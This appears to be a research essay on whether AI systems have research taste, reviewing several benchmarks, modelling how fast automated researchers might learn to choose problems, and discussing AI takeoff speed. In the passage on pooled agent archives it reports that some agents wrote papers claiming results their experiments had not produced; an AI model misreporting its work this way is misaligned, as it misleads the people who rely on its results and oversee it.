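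Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. They had also worked on the questions for months, while the agents had six days. Still, some of the faults were obvious enough that the reviewers' biases probably didn't decide the outcome, and GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of these faults in a third run with different software.

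The same model, Opus 4.8, did better in TasteVal, where its compute multiplier was 0.84, close to the best of several experts, and its final score was slightly higher than theirs. Part of the gap may come from the longer and messier task, since running Opus 4.8 as both Researcher and Coder in TasteVal barely changed its multiplier. The most obvious remaining difference is that in TasteVal the agent learned after each experiment whether it was getting closer. Opus 5.5 is about 2.7 times as efficient as Opus 4.8 by TasteVal's measure, so newer models might do better on open questions too. But the hidden-score results suggest that they would also lose much of their advantage there.

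### Is this taste or optimisation?

An obvious objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well a model can raise a given number, which isn't taste. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point about AI research benchmarks in general in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect AI to speed up work with easily checked results, such as making existing systems more efficient, but do not think such work will lead to explosive progress. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in that debate.

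The objection is partly right. Deciding which two dozen experiments deserve 40 hours of processor time is part of experimental taste, and the best models did it better than experienced researchers. But a reliable score leaves researchers with much less to interpret. If they are trying to lower a number, they need to know that a change helped, but often not why. Finding out whether a model's internal signals are useful requires deciding what evidence would answer the question and how much of it is enough, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to do. TasteVal is therefore much better evidence about designing experiments than about drawing conclusions from them.

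Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge most of these limits. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, every problem fits on one processor, and no problem requires working with other researchers. They add that progress so far has come from tuning and adapting known methods, and may slow if further gains need new ideas. Other limits lead the results to understate what the models can do. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the best software or instructions for the models, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A laboratory could spend the difference on more attempts or on letting the model think longer.

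The objection matters less the more AI research resembles TasteVal. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how far progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions rather than on improving well-defined measures. Training a large model involves a lot of work on well-defined measures, such as choosing data and settings to reduce the model's prediction error. TasteVal's results probably apply better to that work than to a question like the one about personas, although nobody has tested whether they hold at the scale of a company's largest runs.

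### Where the models' skill came from

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the leading AI companies may not yet be training models for experimental taste directly, though companies don't publish everything they train their models on. If so, the improvement since December 2025 is a by-product of models becoming more capable in general, and nobody had to set up a programme of costly experiments to teach a model to design small machine-learning experiments as well as an expert. That would support the weak form of the claim that AI can develop taste cheaply, at least for this kind of experiment.

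AI models that design experiments well may not have learned this from reading alone. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning on programming and other tasks with checkable answers. Some of those tasks may involve training small models and seeing how they perform, which would be similar practice. Unless a company reveals what feedback its models received, outsiders can't tell how much the models learned from papers and code and how much they learned by trial and error.

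The results also don't show that a model with good taste can do without experiments. At a multiplier of 2.3, work that takes the expert 40 hours of processor time still takes the model about 17. However, each model started every attempt with no memory of the others, so it relied on its general skill and used the experiments to learn about the specific problem.

Machine learning is also an unusually easy field to learn experiment design in. Researchers publish enormous amounts of code and results, and a small experiment costs a few dollars and finishes within hours. In biology, experiments can take weeks, and many results are never published. The models' rapid progress on TasteVal is weak evidence that they could learn to design experiments equally well in fields with far fewer published results and much slower feedback.

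## How well does AI choose problems and judge proposals?

In TasteVal, the problem was already chosen, and the best model used processor time 2.3 times as efficiently as Jaffe and Sherburn's experts. Choosing a problem is harder to test because nobody can score the choice when it is made. Between June and November 2026, four projects tried different substitutes for that score: how a research session turned out, what experienced researchers preferred, what scientists went on to publish, and how AI proposals compared with a famous scholar's papers.

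### Choosing the next step

The smallest of these choices is what to do next in an investigation. Anthropic looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could also see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

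A model doesn't need good judgment to beat a choice that was a known mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, and it ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. There the models won only about 20% of the time. If a share *d* of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, a model would beat the researcher in

$$0.64\,d+0.20\,(1-d)$$

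of them. With one detour in ten decisions, that comes to 24%. The model would draw level only if 68% of the researchers' decisions were detours. Many real decisions fall somewhere in between, so this is rough, but a 64% score on selected mistakes is clearly compatible with much worse judgment overall.

The 64% is probably too high and the 20% too low, because the judge had the results of the researcher's choice but none for the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. A sensible step that failed through bad luck looks like a mistake, which favours the model because its untried suggestion has no failure to count against it. In the 127 strong moments, hindsight favoured the researcher instead.

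The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 4% of the time. But the decisions were about how to pursue a question a researcher had already chosen, so they mostly test experimental taste.

### Judging proposals

Judging whole proposals is closer to problem selection. To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

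The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not been in that researcher's discussion. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion increased agreement only for the judgments that researchers felt sure about, which were less than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues kept these judgments and dropped any pair of proposals whose scores differed by less than two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. On 50 of these pairs, they could check this directly with researchers who had scored both proposals, and they report 83% agreement. Both figures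 describe only the clearest cases, since experienced researchers agreed on a typical pair of these proposals about as often as expected by chance.

Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. That is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would do as well about half the time. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

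Those figures imply that Fable 5 got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. In these pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, so part of Fable 5's shortfall came from misunderstanding the task.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though Baig and colleagues place them among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

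Baig and colleagues' test was also harder for models because Opus 4.6 had already filtered the proposals. It went through its own ideas in several rounds, keeping the ones it rated best. This probably removed most flaws that a language model could spot before the researchers saw the proposals, leaving differences that Opus 4.6 had missed. Models might do considerably better at judging unfiltered proposals.

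When shown examples of the researchers' ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 48% to 54%, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often just noted which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. In 23% they disagreed about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. Experiments can't settle how much novelty is worth, but they could settle the disagreements about facts, so a judge who had seen more results should do better on those.

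### Proposing what a field does next

IdeaTaste, the benchmark that compares AI proposals with papers published in 2026, covers four areas of computer science. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to reduce each paper and proposal to five items: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model checked how many of a human paper's items appeared in the most similar proposals, giving more weight to items that papers rarely share. The researchers set a human baseline by comparing the 2026 papers with one another in the same way. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents reached about 18% of that baseline on ideas and 26% on the papers they cited.

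Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents found the directions that scientists pursued but not the concrete approaches. They looked most closely at automated research, where agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers but only about half of the combinations. The agents almost never arrived at the same approach or plan.

But Zhong and colleagues had assigned those agents their topics, in proportion to how common each topic was in the literature. When the same model chose freely, its proposals covered only 36 different tasks, compared with 200 in an equal number of human papers. The number rose only to 39 when the model was given a map of the field showing how crowded each direction was. This failure to choose a wider range of problems weakens the conclusion that finding directions is the easier part.

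The low score on approaches is harder to interpret because people seldom share approaches either. In machine learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with a similar paper, but only 4% shared an approach. The published approaches had also held up in experiments, and the researchers may have tried several others first, while the agents could only search the literature and write. The researchers could also read what others published in early 2026, which the agents could not. Some of the gap must therefore come from what the researchers learned during their projects, and IdeaTaste can't separate that from better taste at the start.

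Resembling human research also doesn't make a proposal good. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents without being told which came from AI. Proposals by Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most human ideas, got an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100, the lowest of the six models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few human ideas and got the highest average of the six, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Each model's average covers only 16 proposals.

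The reviewers mostly doubted that AI proposals matching nothing were opportunities everyone else had overlooked. They rated these proposals 26 points below unmatched human papers on expected success, while the difference for matched ones was 15 points. However, they correctly identified AI proposals 86% of the time, which may have influenced their scores. Their expectations may also be wrong, since specialists in the earlier test of 45 pairs of AI ideas did no better than chance at picking the one that worked.

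The match barely improved when the models wrote up to 17 times as many proposals. Most of the six were small or open-weight models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the leading models of late 2026 might do better.

### Better designs, weaker questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) tested the same AI proposals on both design and choice of question. Their test, SnyderBench, compared the proposals with highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who once supervised Hall. They showed 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics.

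The graders were language models and PhD candidates who did not know Snyder's work well. They compared an AI proposal with a condensed Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answers.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which cannot separate the policy's effects from whatever led those states to adopt it. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder's designs more often than not. These models look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines who is affected. But the graders found most of the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's.

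The comparison made it easier for the AI proposals to score well on design. Snyder had to find real data and carry out each study, while a model's proposal only had to look convincing. Many of Snyder's papers are also decades old, and political scientists now expect stronger evidence of cause and effect. It was harder for the AI proposals to score well on their questions, because Hall and Myers compared typical AI proposals with highlights from a long career, and Snyder had already studied some of the best questions in that style.

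The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful idea in a field like politics, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with blind grading, unless the graders could tell who wrote what. Low agreement alone doesn't justify the first, because Snyder's questions could be better on average even if nobody could reliably rank any two questions. For example, two graders might each prefer Snyder's question 70% of the time, yet agree no more than chance would predict about which of the models' questions are the exceptions.

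### Is the gap between designing and choosing real?

The results of SnyderBench and IdeaTaste seem to conflict about what AI is bad at. Models in SnyderBench produced good designs but weak questions, while those in IdeaTaste matched the problems people chose more often than the approaches people took. Much of the conflict comes from the scoring. SnyderBench's graders rewarded any convincing design, but an IdeaTaste agent got credit for an approach only if it resembled a published one. Because a problem can have many good solutions, most good approaches would score nothing.

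Another possibility is that the models choose nearly as well as they design, and only look worse because human opinion is a noisy measure. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability *A*, where

$$A=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

TASTE's 77% agreement gives a *q* of 87%. A judge with perfect taste would score 87% on the benchmark, because the other 13% of the labels would be wrong. Agreement was 53% on the researchers' scores before discussion and filtering, so a perfect judge would score 62% on those. TasteVal has no such ceiling, because a computer measures the result.

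But correcting for this noise doesn't close the gap on TASTE. If 13% of the labels are wrong, Fable 5's score of 60% implies that it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time, compared with 87% for the researchers. The researchers' figure may be too high, because all ten came from two organisations in the same research community and some of their agreement may reflect shared mistakes or preferences.

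The models are clearly worse at predicting which proposals experts will favour than at designing small machine-learning experiments. It is less clear that they choose worse problems. The closest evidence is that the free agents in IdeaTaste chose a narrow range of tasks, which is a weakness by any standard of quality, but this finding comes from a detailed look at one model in one field.

### What counts as a good choice of problem?

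A benchmark that rewards agreement with people can't show that a model has better taste than they do. In the 1940s, a model that recommended studying how continents move would have scored badly against most geologists' preferences, just as a model with poor taste would have. Training on citations or journal tiers has the same limitation.

Later publications are also a doubtful standard because they don't show how much difference a project would make. A project's value is what the world gains from it beyond what would have happened without it, so it is small if another group would have published the same result a month later. IdeaTaste gives a model the most credit for ideas that other people were about to pursue. A scientist with excellent taste might score badly by choosing important problems that everyone else had neglected.

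Actual outcomes are a better standard, but Anthropic could observe them only for the path the researcher took. Comparing two choices fairly requires trying both.

### A test that could reveal better taste

A fair test would carry out projects that people and AI disagree about. It could work like this:

1. Researchers and AI models propose questions in one field, each small enough to answer in a few weeks. An editor rewrites them in the same style to hide where they came from.
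2. A panel of experts and an AI judge separately rank all the proposals. The organisers pick pairs that the two rank in opposite orders.
3. Similar teams carry out both projects in each pair on equal budgets, without knowing who preferred which.
4. Other researchers then attempt a set of practical tasks in the field. Chance decides which of them first read the results of a given project. The project's value is how much better its readers do than everyone else.
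5. The judge whose preferred projects turn out to be more valuable has better taste, at least for problems of this size.

The fourth step measures the value of information directly, by checking whether the results help readers make better decisions. A popular finding that improved no one's decisions would score zero. In machine learning, the readers could be copies of a single model, which would make this step much cheaper.

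The number of projects needed depends on how much better one judge is than the other. If the AI judge's choice were the better one in 70% of the disputed pairs, the organisers would need about 47 pairs, or 94 projects, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the figure were 60%, they would need about 194 pairs, or 388 projects. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model use for each of their automated research projects. At that price, the smaller test would cost about $280,000 and the larger one $1.2 million, not counting processors and readers. But their agents gave up on good ideas too early, which makes a good problem look like a bad one. Human teams would be more reliable but far more expensive.

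The practical tasks would also miss results that are useful in ways the organisers didn't foresee. Experts on the same questions could catch some of these by reading the finished work, as in the "shadow evaluations" of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Here, though, the experts wouldn't be told whether a person or a model had proposed each question.

Research on some problems takes years to produce useful results, so a test lasting weeks would undervalue them. For these problems, a funding agency could award some grants by lottery, including a few to applications its panel wanted to reject. On the day of the draw, the agency would record how the panel and an AI judge each ranked the applications. Ten years later, it would compare both rankings with what the funded projects had produced.

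## How fast could automated researchers learn to choose good problems?

How fast an automated researcher could learn to choose good problems depends on how many research outcomes it sees, how long each one takes, how much it learns from each, and how long those lessons remain valid. Nobody has measured these quantities for problem selection, but a simple model can illustrate how they interact.

### Taste as a stock

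Sourbut compares taste to a stock of capital. Results from experiments add to it, and it loses value as the frontier of the field moves and old intuitions stop applying. Let *K* be the stock, counted in lessons that still hold. A researcher has *N* projects under way at once. Each takes *τ* years to show whether its problem was worth choosing, and each result adds *s* lessons. If lessons go out of date at a rate *δ* per year, then

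$$\frac{dK}{dt}=\frac{sN}{\tau}-\delta K$$

The stock stops growing when lessons go out of date as fast as new ones arrive. Setting the left side to zero gives the level at which it settles:

$$K^*=\frac{sN}{\tau\delta}$$

A researcher who starts with nothing learns nothing until the first projects finish. After that, the stock approaches its final level along a curve:

$$K(t)=K^*\left(1-e^{-\delta(t-\tau)}\right)\quad\text{for } t>\tau$$

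All the inputs to the model below are illustrative. Suppose a scientist runs two projects at a time, each lasting five years and teaching one lesson, and also follows 20 colleagues' projects, learning a fifth as much from each. The scientist then gains 1.2 lessons a year. If *δ* is 0.05, their stock of lessons would eventually level off at 24, and would be about 20 after a 40-year career. Twenty lessons will serve as the mark of an expert.

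### What copies gain by pooling results

The main argument for fast learning is that all the copies of an AI system can learn from what any one of them observes. In an online exchange with Sourbut, another participant imagined a field that needs 1,000 experiments to advance its frontier one step. A human expert might see 10 of them, but an AI system would see all 1,000. The participant expected AI systems to gain more relevant experience in under a year than a human expert gains in a lifetime. Sourbut replied that people also learn from each other's results, with some loss, and was unsure whether a year would be enough in most fields.

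The example matters more than it first appears to, because experiments are also what makes old taste obsolete. Suppose each step of the frontier wipes out a fraction *d* of a researcher's taste, and the researcher sees *m* results per step. The stock settles where the gain per step, *sm*, equals the loss, *dK*, so

$$K^*=\frac{sm}{d}$$

The level at which taste settles does not depend on the number of projects or their length. If a field runs its experiments ten times as fast, its frontier also moves ten times as fast, so everyone's taste settles at the same level as before. Seeing a larger share of the results raises that level, by a factor of 100 in the example.

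Two corrections shrink this advantage. If the human expert learns a fifth as much from the other 990 experiments as from their own 10, they get the equivalent of 208, and the factor falls to about 5. The results may also repeat one another. Copies of one system tend to choose similar projects for similar reasons, and a flawed measurement misleads them all. If any two results have a correlation of *ρ*, then *m* of them carry as much information about a general question as

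$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With a correlation of 0.01, the AI system's 1,000 results are worth 91 and the expert's 10 are worth 9. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth 9.9 and 5.3, and no number of results could be worth more than 10.

Experiments with teams of agents suggest that pooling results helps, at least when a score shows which results to trust. In *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), agents wrote 40 short papers in a row on how to prompt a small language model to solve math problems. Agents that could read their own earlier papers raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%, while agents that couldn't stalled at about 74% after roughly ten attempts.

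Schmidgall and Moor then ran three such laboratories in parallel with a shared archive. These reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. Their best final result, 79.8%, was only a little higher than the single laboratory's, although they wrote 120 papers in total and cost three times as much. Some of the agents' papers also reported results that their experiments had not produced, so people had to check the code and output by hand. Without those checks, false results in a shared archive would mislead every agent that used it.

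*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents, built on the same model, that shared their successes and failures. The team needed 34 experiments to train a small language model to a given standard, and the single agent needed 65. But the team also criticised each other's proposals before running them, so sharing results may account for only part of the difference.

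Sharing experience can also make agents' results worse. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), four agents tried to write faster code for graphics processors. Letting them share experience made the code faster in five of seven comparisons and slower in the other two. On one task, the best code took 0.523 milliseconds when the agents worked separately, 0.593 when they shared, and 0.392 when they shared and had different roles. Sharing with different roles gave the best result in all seven comparisons. A plausible reason that sharing alone sometimes hurt is that agents who read the same notes start trying the same things, though the experiment did not measure how varied their ideas were.

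A similar convergence appears in *Athanor* (2026), where four agents worked on further training for a language model. They shared little until almost 16 hours in, when the operator told them that the team's result was the one that would count, a rule missing from their instructions. Sharing then became very fast, with all four using one agent's improvement within six hours of its first use. But the team also nearly merged into one line of work. Of the 32 versions they evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents.

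In all four experiments, people chose the goal and a computer could score each attempt. Copies that pooled their experience of choosing problems would have no such score, so they would first have to agree on which choices had turned out well.

### Transfer and deeper reading of results

A system could also start work in a new field with taste it learned elsewhere. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. The system evidently recognised that the trick applied in places where few people would look, but this skill at solving problems may not help in judging which problems are worth solving.

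The evidence from human careers is mixed. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who change discipline when they start a doctorate are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to have exceptional impact. *Become a better you* (2021) found that established scientists who moved further from their original topics were more likely to have their later papers cited more than their early ones. Some of them may have moved to fashionable fields where papers get more citations in general. Neither study measured taste directly. An AI system that has read the literature of every field would also lose less by changing fields than a person does.

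The remaining way to learn faster is to get more out of each result. The final stock of taste is proportional to *s*, so a system that draws twice as many lessons from each project ends up with twice the taste without extra experiments. Gao, Fang and Zitnik's team did something similar. After each improvement, some agents worked out which feature had caused it and proposed variants, and the team kept a register of dead ends with the reason for each. Sourbut thinks this learning efficiency is the main thing that could make AI researchers better than people, because adding more researchers brings quickly diminishing returns. But the approach is limited, because when a project fails partly through bad luck, studying that project alone won't show how much luck contributed.

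### Why waiting is hard to avoid

The model treats 1,000 projects run at once as equal to 1,000 run one after another, but a researcher who runs projects at the same time can't use the results of one to design the next. Suppose a researcher wants to know at which of 1,024 settings a method starts to fail. Testing the middle setting first and halving the range each time takes 10 tests. Running all the tests at once takes 1,023, but looking at the results just once partway through reduces the total to 62.

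When the choice is which problem to work on, a round can last years. The delay also makes the lesson less useful, because it concerns a choice made long ago. A lesson that arrives after five years has lost 22% of its value in a field where *δ* is 0.05, and 92% where *δ* is 0.5. The formula for *K*\* ignores this loss, so it overestimates the value of slow projects in fast-moving fields.

Reading old records would give a system a head start, especially in fields that change slowly. Half of what it read would still hold after 14 years in a field that changes at a rate of 0.05 per year, but after only about eight months at a rate of 1.

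### The Goodhart Singularity

A more radical objection is that the results a system would need may not exist at all. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that slow, laborious contact with the world is the only such source. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed's argument runs roughly as follows:

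1. AI systems become good at what they practise.
2. For most tasks, the written record contains commentary on the task and no record of anyone doing it. Training on it is like learning chess from commentary without the games.
3. Learning more efficiently doesn't help where there is nothing to learn from. In the stock model, if *N* is zero then no value of *s* produces any taste.
4. Simulation doesn't help either, because researchers cannot check a simulation of something they don't yet understand. Much of the missing information is about what people want, and it comes into existence only when they choose between real options.
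5. An AI system shut in a datacentre would therefore get better at its own tests while drifting away from what matters outside.

Reed doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. An engineer could learn that only by sending prototypes to the front. Reed also considers the reply that a system could invent a better way to learn on the job, and answers that the system would need real and varied problems to tell whether the new method was better.

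There is some evidence of the drift Reed predicts. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares databases of software vulnerabilities over a period when AI took on more of the search for them. The number of known vulnerabilities grew much faster than the number that attackers actually exploit, and the more severe categories grew more slowly than the rest. The number of discoveries seems to have risen faster than their total importance. Alternatively, attackers may have limited time and exploit about the same number however many researchers find.

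Reed's conclusion is too strong for research in general. Coding is an exception by Reed's own account, because programs are text and a company that builds AI is its own customer. Mathematics is another, since a theorem's value to other mathematicians depends mostly on what else it helps prove. Reed's argument is also about an isolated system. A company whose models serve millions of scientists and engineers hears about new problems every day, though it may not find out how the work on them turned out. Reed's objection is strongest for questions whose importance depends on people's needs and preferences, such as what patients can tolerate or what would make a policy work.

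### Five kinds of research

The table applies the model to five kinds of research. The values are guesses, chosen to show how the answer depends on them. In each row the system starts with no lessons, and the last column shows how long it takes to reach the expert's 20.

| Kind of research | Projects at once (*N*) | Lessons per result (*s*) | Wait for an answer (*τ*) | Obsolescence per year (*δ*) | Final stock (*K*\*) | Time to 20 lessons |
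|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 weeks | 1 | 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| Small machine-learning experiments | 300 | 0.1 | 3 months | 1 | 120 | 5 months |
| Frontier training runs | 3 | 5 | 6 months | 0.7 | 43 | 17 months |
| Laboratory biology | 100 | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.1 | 250 | 3 years |
| Clinical or social questions | 20 | 1 | 7 years | 0.05 | 57 | 16 years |

**Mathematics.** Software can check a formal proof within minutes or hours, and progress has been fast. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal models. A month earlier, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026),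 in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

But people had already chosen these problems. djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, so each had attracted mathematicians' attention before any AI system solved it. Choosing and stating a problem well can take a lot of work. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, some ambiguous, and worked out the most sensible version of each.

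OpenAI's 4,000 attempts could still help a system quickly learn which problems it is likely to solve, because they show which problems were solved and which were not, on a scale that no mathematician could match in a lifetime. Learning to judge a problem's importance is harder. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare problems in pairs and rank them by importance, but one of its criteria is how famous a problem already is, which can't be used to judge a new question.

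The six weeks in the table are therefore based on the assumption that a theorem's importance can be judged by how soon other AI-written proofs use it. That use can come quickly. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in OpenAI's release cite its main result on the Riemann zeta function. But a large community of AI systems could cite each other's work on questions that interest nobody else. If a system had to wait five years for mathematicians to decide what mattered, its stock of lessons would level off at 20 and never pass the expert's, even before subtracting those that were out of date when they arrived.

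**Small machine-learning experiments.** Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but on problems that people had chosen in advance. Choosing the problems could become learnable in about half a year if a project can be judged by whether its results help later projects. Researchers could measure that by giving the results to some copies of a model and not to others. Schmidgall and Moor's agents produced a paper in 1.4 hours for about $3, so researchers could run many such projects. Without a measure of usefulness, the agents could produce thousands of papers and learn only how to raise scores.

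For frontier training runs, the problem is choosing which methods to use in the next very large model. A company can afford only a few such runs, and competitors keep most of their results secret, so lessons are pooled only within each company. The estimate of 17 months assumes that each run yields five separate lessons, for instance because researchers use smaller models to forecast the effects of several changes and then check each forecast against the large run. If a run yields only one lesson, because nobody can tell which of many changes helped, the stock of lessons levels off at about 9 and never reaches 20.

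In laboratory biology, robots can cut the number of experiments in a search by a factor of about six, but they don't make cells grow faster, and a biologist may need several rounds of experiments to see that a line of research is unproductive. An estimate of about three years for learning to choose good problems depends on someone funding 100 varied projects at once and following all of them to the end, including those that look unpromising. The lessons go out of date slowly enough to remain useful.

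**Clinical and social questions.** It can take years of trials and use to learn whether a treatment was worth developing, and a social policy can take as long to show its effects. With 20 projects at a time, the system needs about 16 years. Running 200 would cut that to about eight, but adding more could never cut it below seven, because the first answers take that long.

An early sign of success would help more. Suppose one-year results have a correlation of 0.5 with the final outcome. A cue judged by these results looks half as strong, so detecting it takes four times as many cases. Each result counts as a quarter of a lesson but arrives seven times sooner, so the system reaches 20 lessons in about five and a half years. This works only if the early sign is equally reliable for all kinds of treatment. If it favours drugs that improve a blood test without helping patients, the system will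 learn to prefer those drugs.

Social questions are even harder because people disagree about what counts as a good outcome. The political scientists who graded proposals for Hall and Myers had no consistent view of which questions were better, and the value of an answer may change with the next election. The model's estimate depends on an agreed measure of success, which does not yet exist for these questions.

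## What does this imply for the speed of AI takeoff?

The speed of takeoff depends mostly on how well AI systems can direct research that improves AI. Once AI systems do all the coding at an AI company, the company will have far more researchers than its processors can run experiments for. How fast its models improve will then depend on how much it learns from each experiment.

### Why computing power could limit automated research

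Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then do 900 times as much thinking, but its computing power would keep growing at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI would progress between 2 and 20 times faster. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments.

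The five interviewees disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought that people already choose well, that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose, and that old experiments offer little guidance on where to look next. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case AI researchers who ran more of those could gain a lot. These are guesses by people from the interviewers' own professional networks, made before AI agents could do much programming.

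Economists describe this constraint with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research output *R* from computing power *C* and labour *L* is

$$R=\left(\tfrac12\,C^{\rho}+\tfrac12\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If *σ* is below 1, output can never exceed a fixed multiple of *C*, however much labour the company adds. The table shows the effect of multiplying labour by 900 at a company that starts with *C* and *L* both equal to 1.

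| Elasticity | Output with 900 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 13 | 88 |
| 1 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 240 | no limit |

The five researchers' guesses fit an elasticity between 0.5 and 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. But the largest models also grew, so a full-size experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of full-size experiments a company could afford, the estimate fell to about zero.

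They lean towards the lower figure, which would make computing power a severe bottleneck. But they had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it stayed proportional to training computing. That comes close to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so their estimate is little help in predicting what companies would do if that number changed.

Better taste raises the limit because it multiplies *R* as a whole. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double output, but a researcher who gets three times as much from each experiment triples it on the same processors. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the extreme case, in which an AI researcher with enough taste could work out the next design from experiments that people have already run, without running new ones.

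That goes further than even the strong claim that taste can develop without costly experiments, because an AI with good taste would still have to run experiments to do research. Taste can help it avoid wasted experiments, but even a perfect search through 1,024 settings takes 10 tests if each test halves the remaining options.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025, makes taste the main driver of a fast takeoff. In this model, research effort is taste, *T*, multiplied by experiment throughput, *X*. Throughput combines coding labour and experiment compute with an elasticity of about 0.87 by default, so automating the coders helps a lot at first and then less and less. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software, then

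$$\frac{dS}{dt}=S^{\,1-\beta}\;T\,X$$

The constant *β* describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Other forecasts use the same growth law but leave out research taste. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), research output depends only on computing power and human labour, which people concentrate on tasks AI can't yet do.

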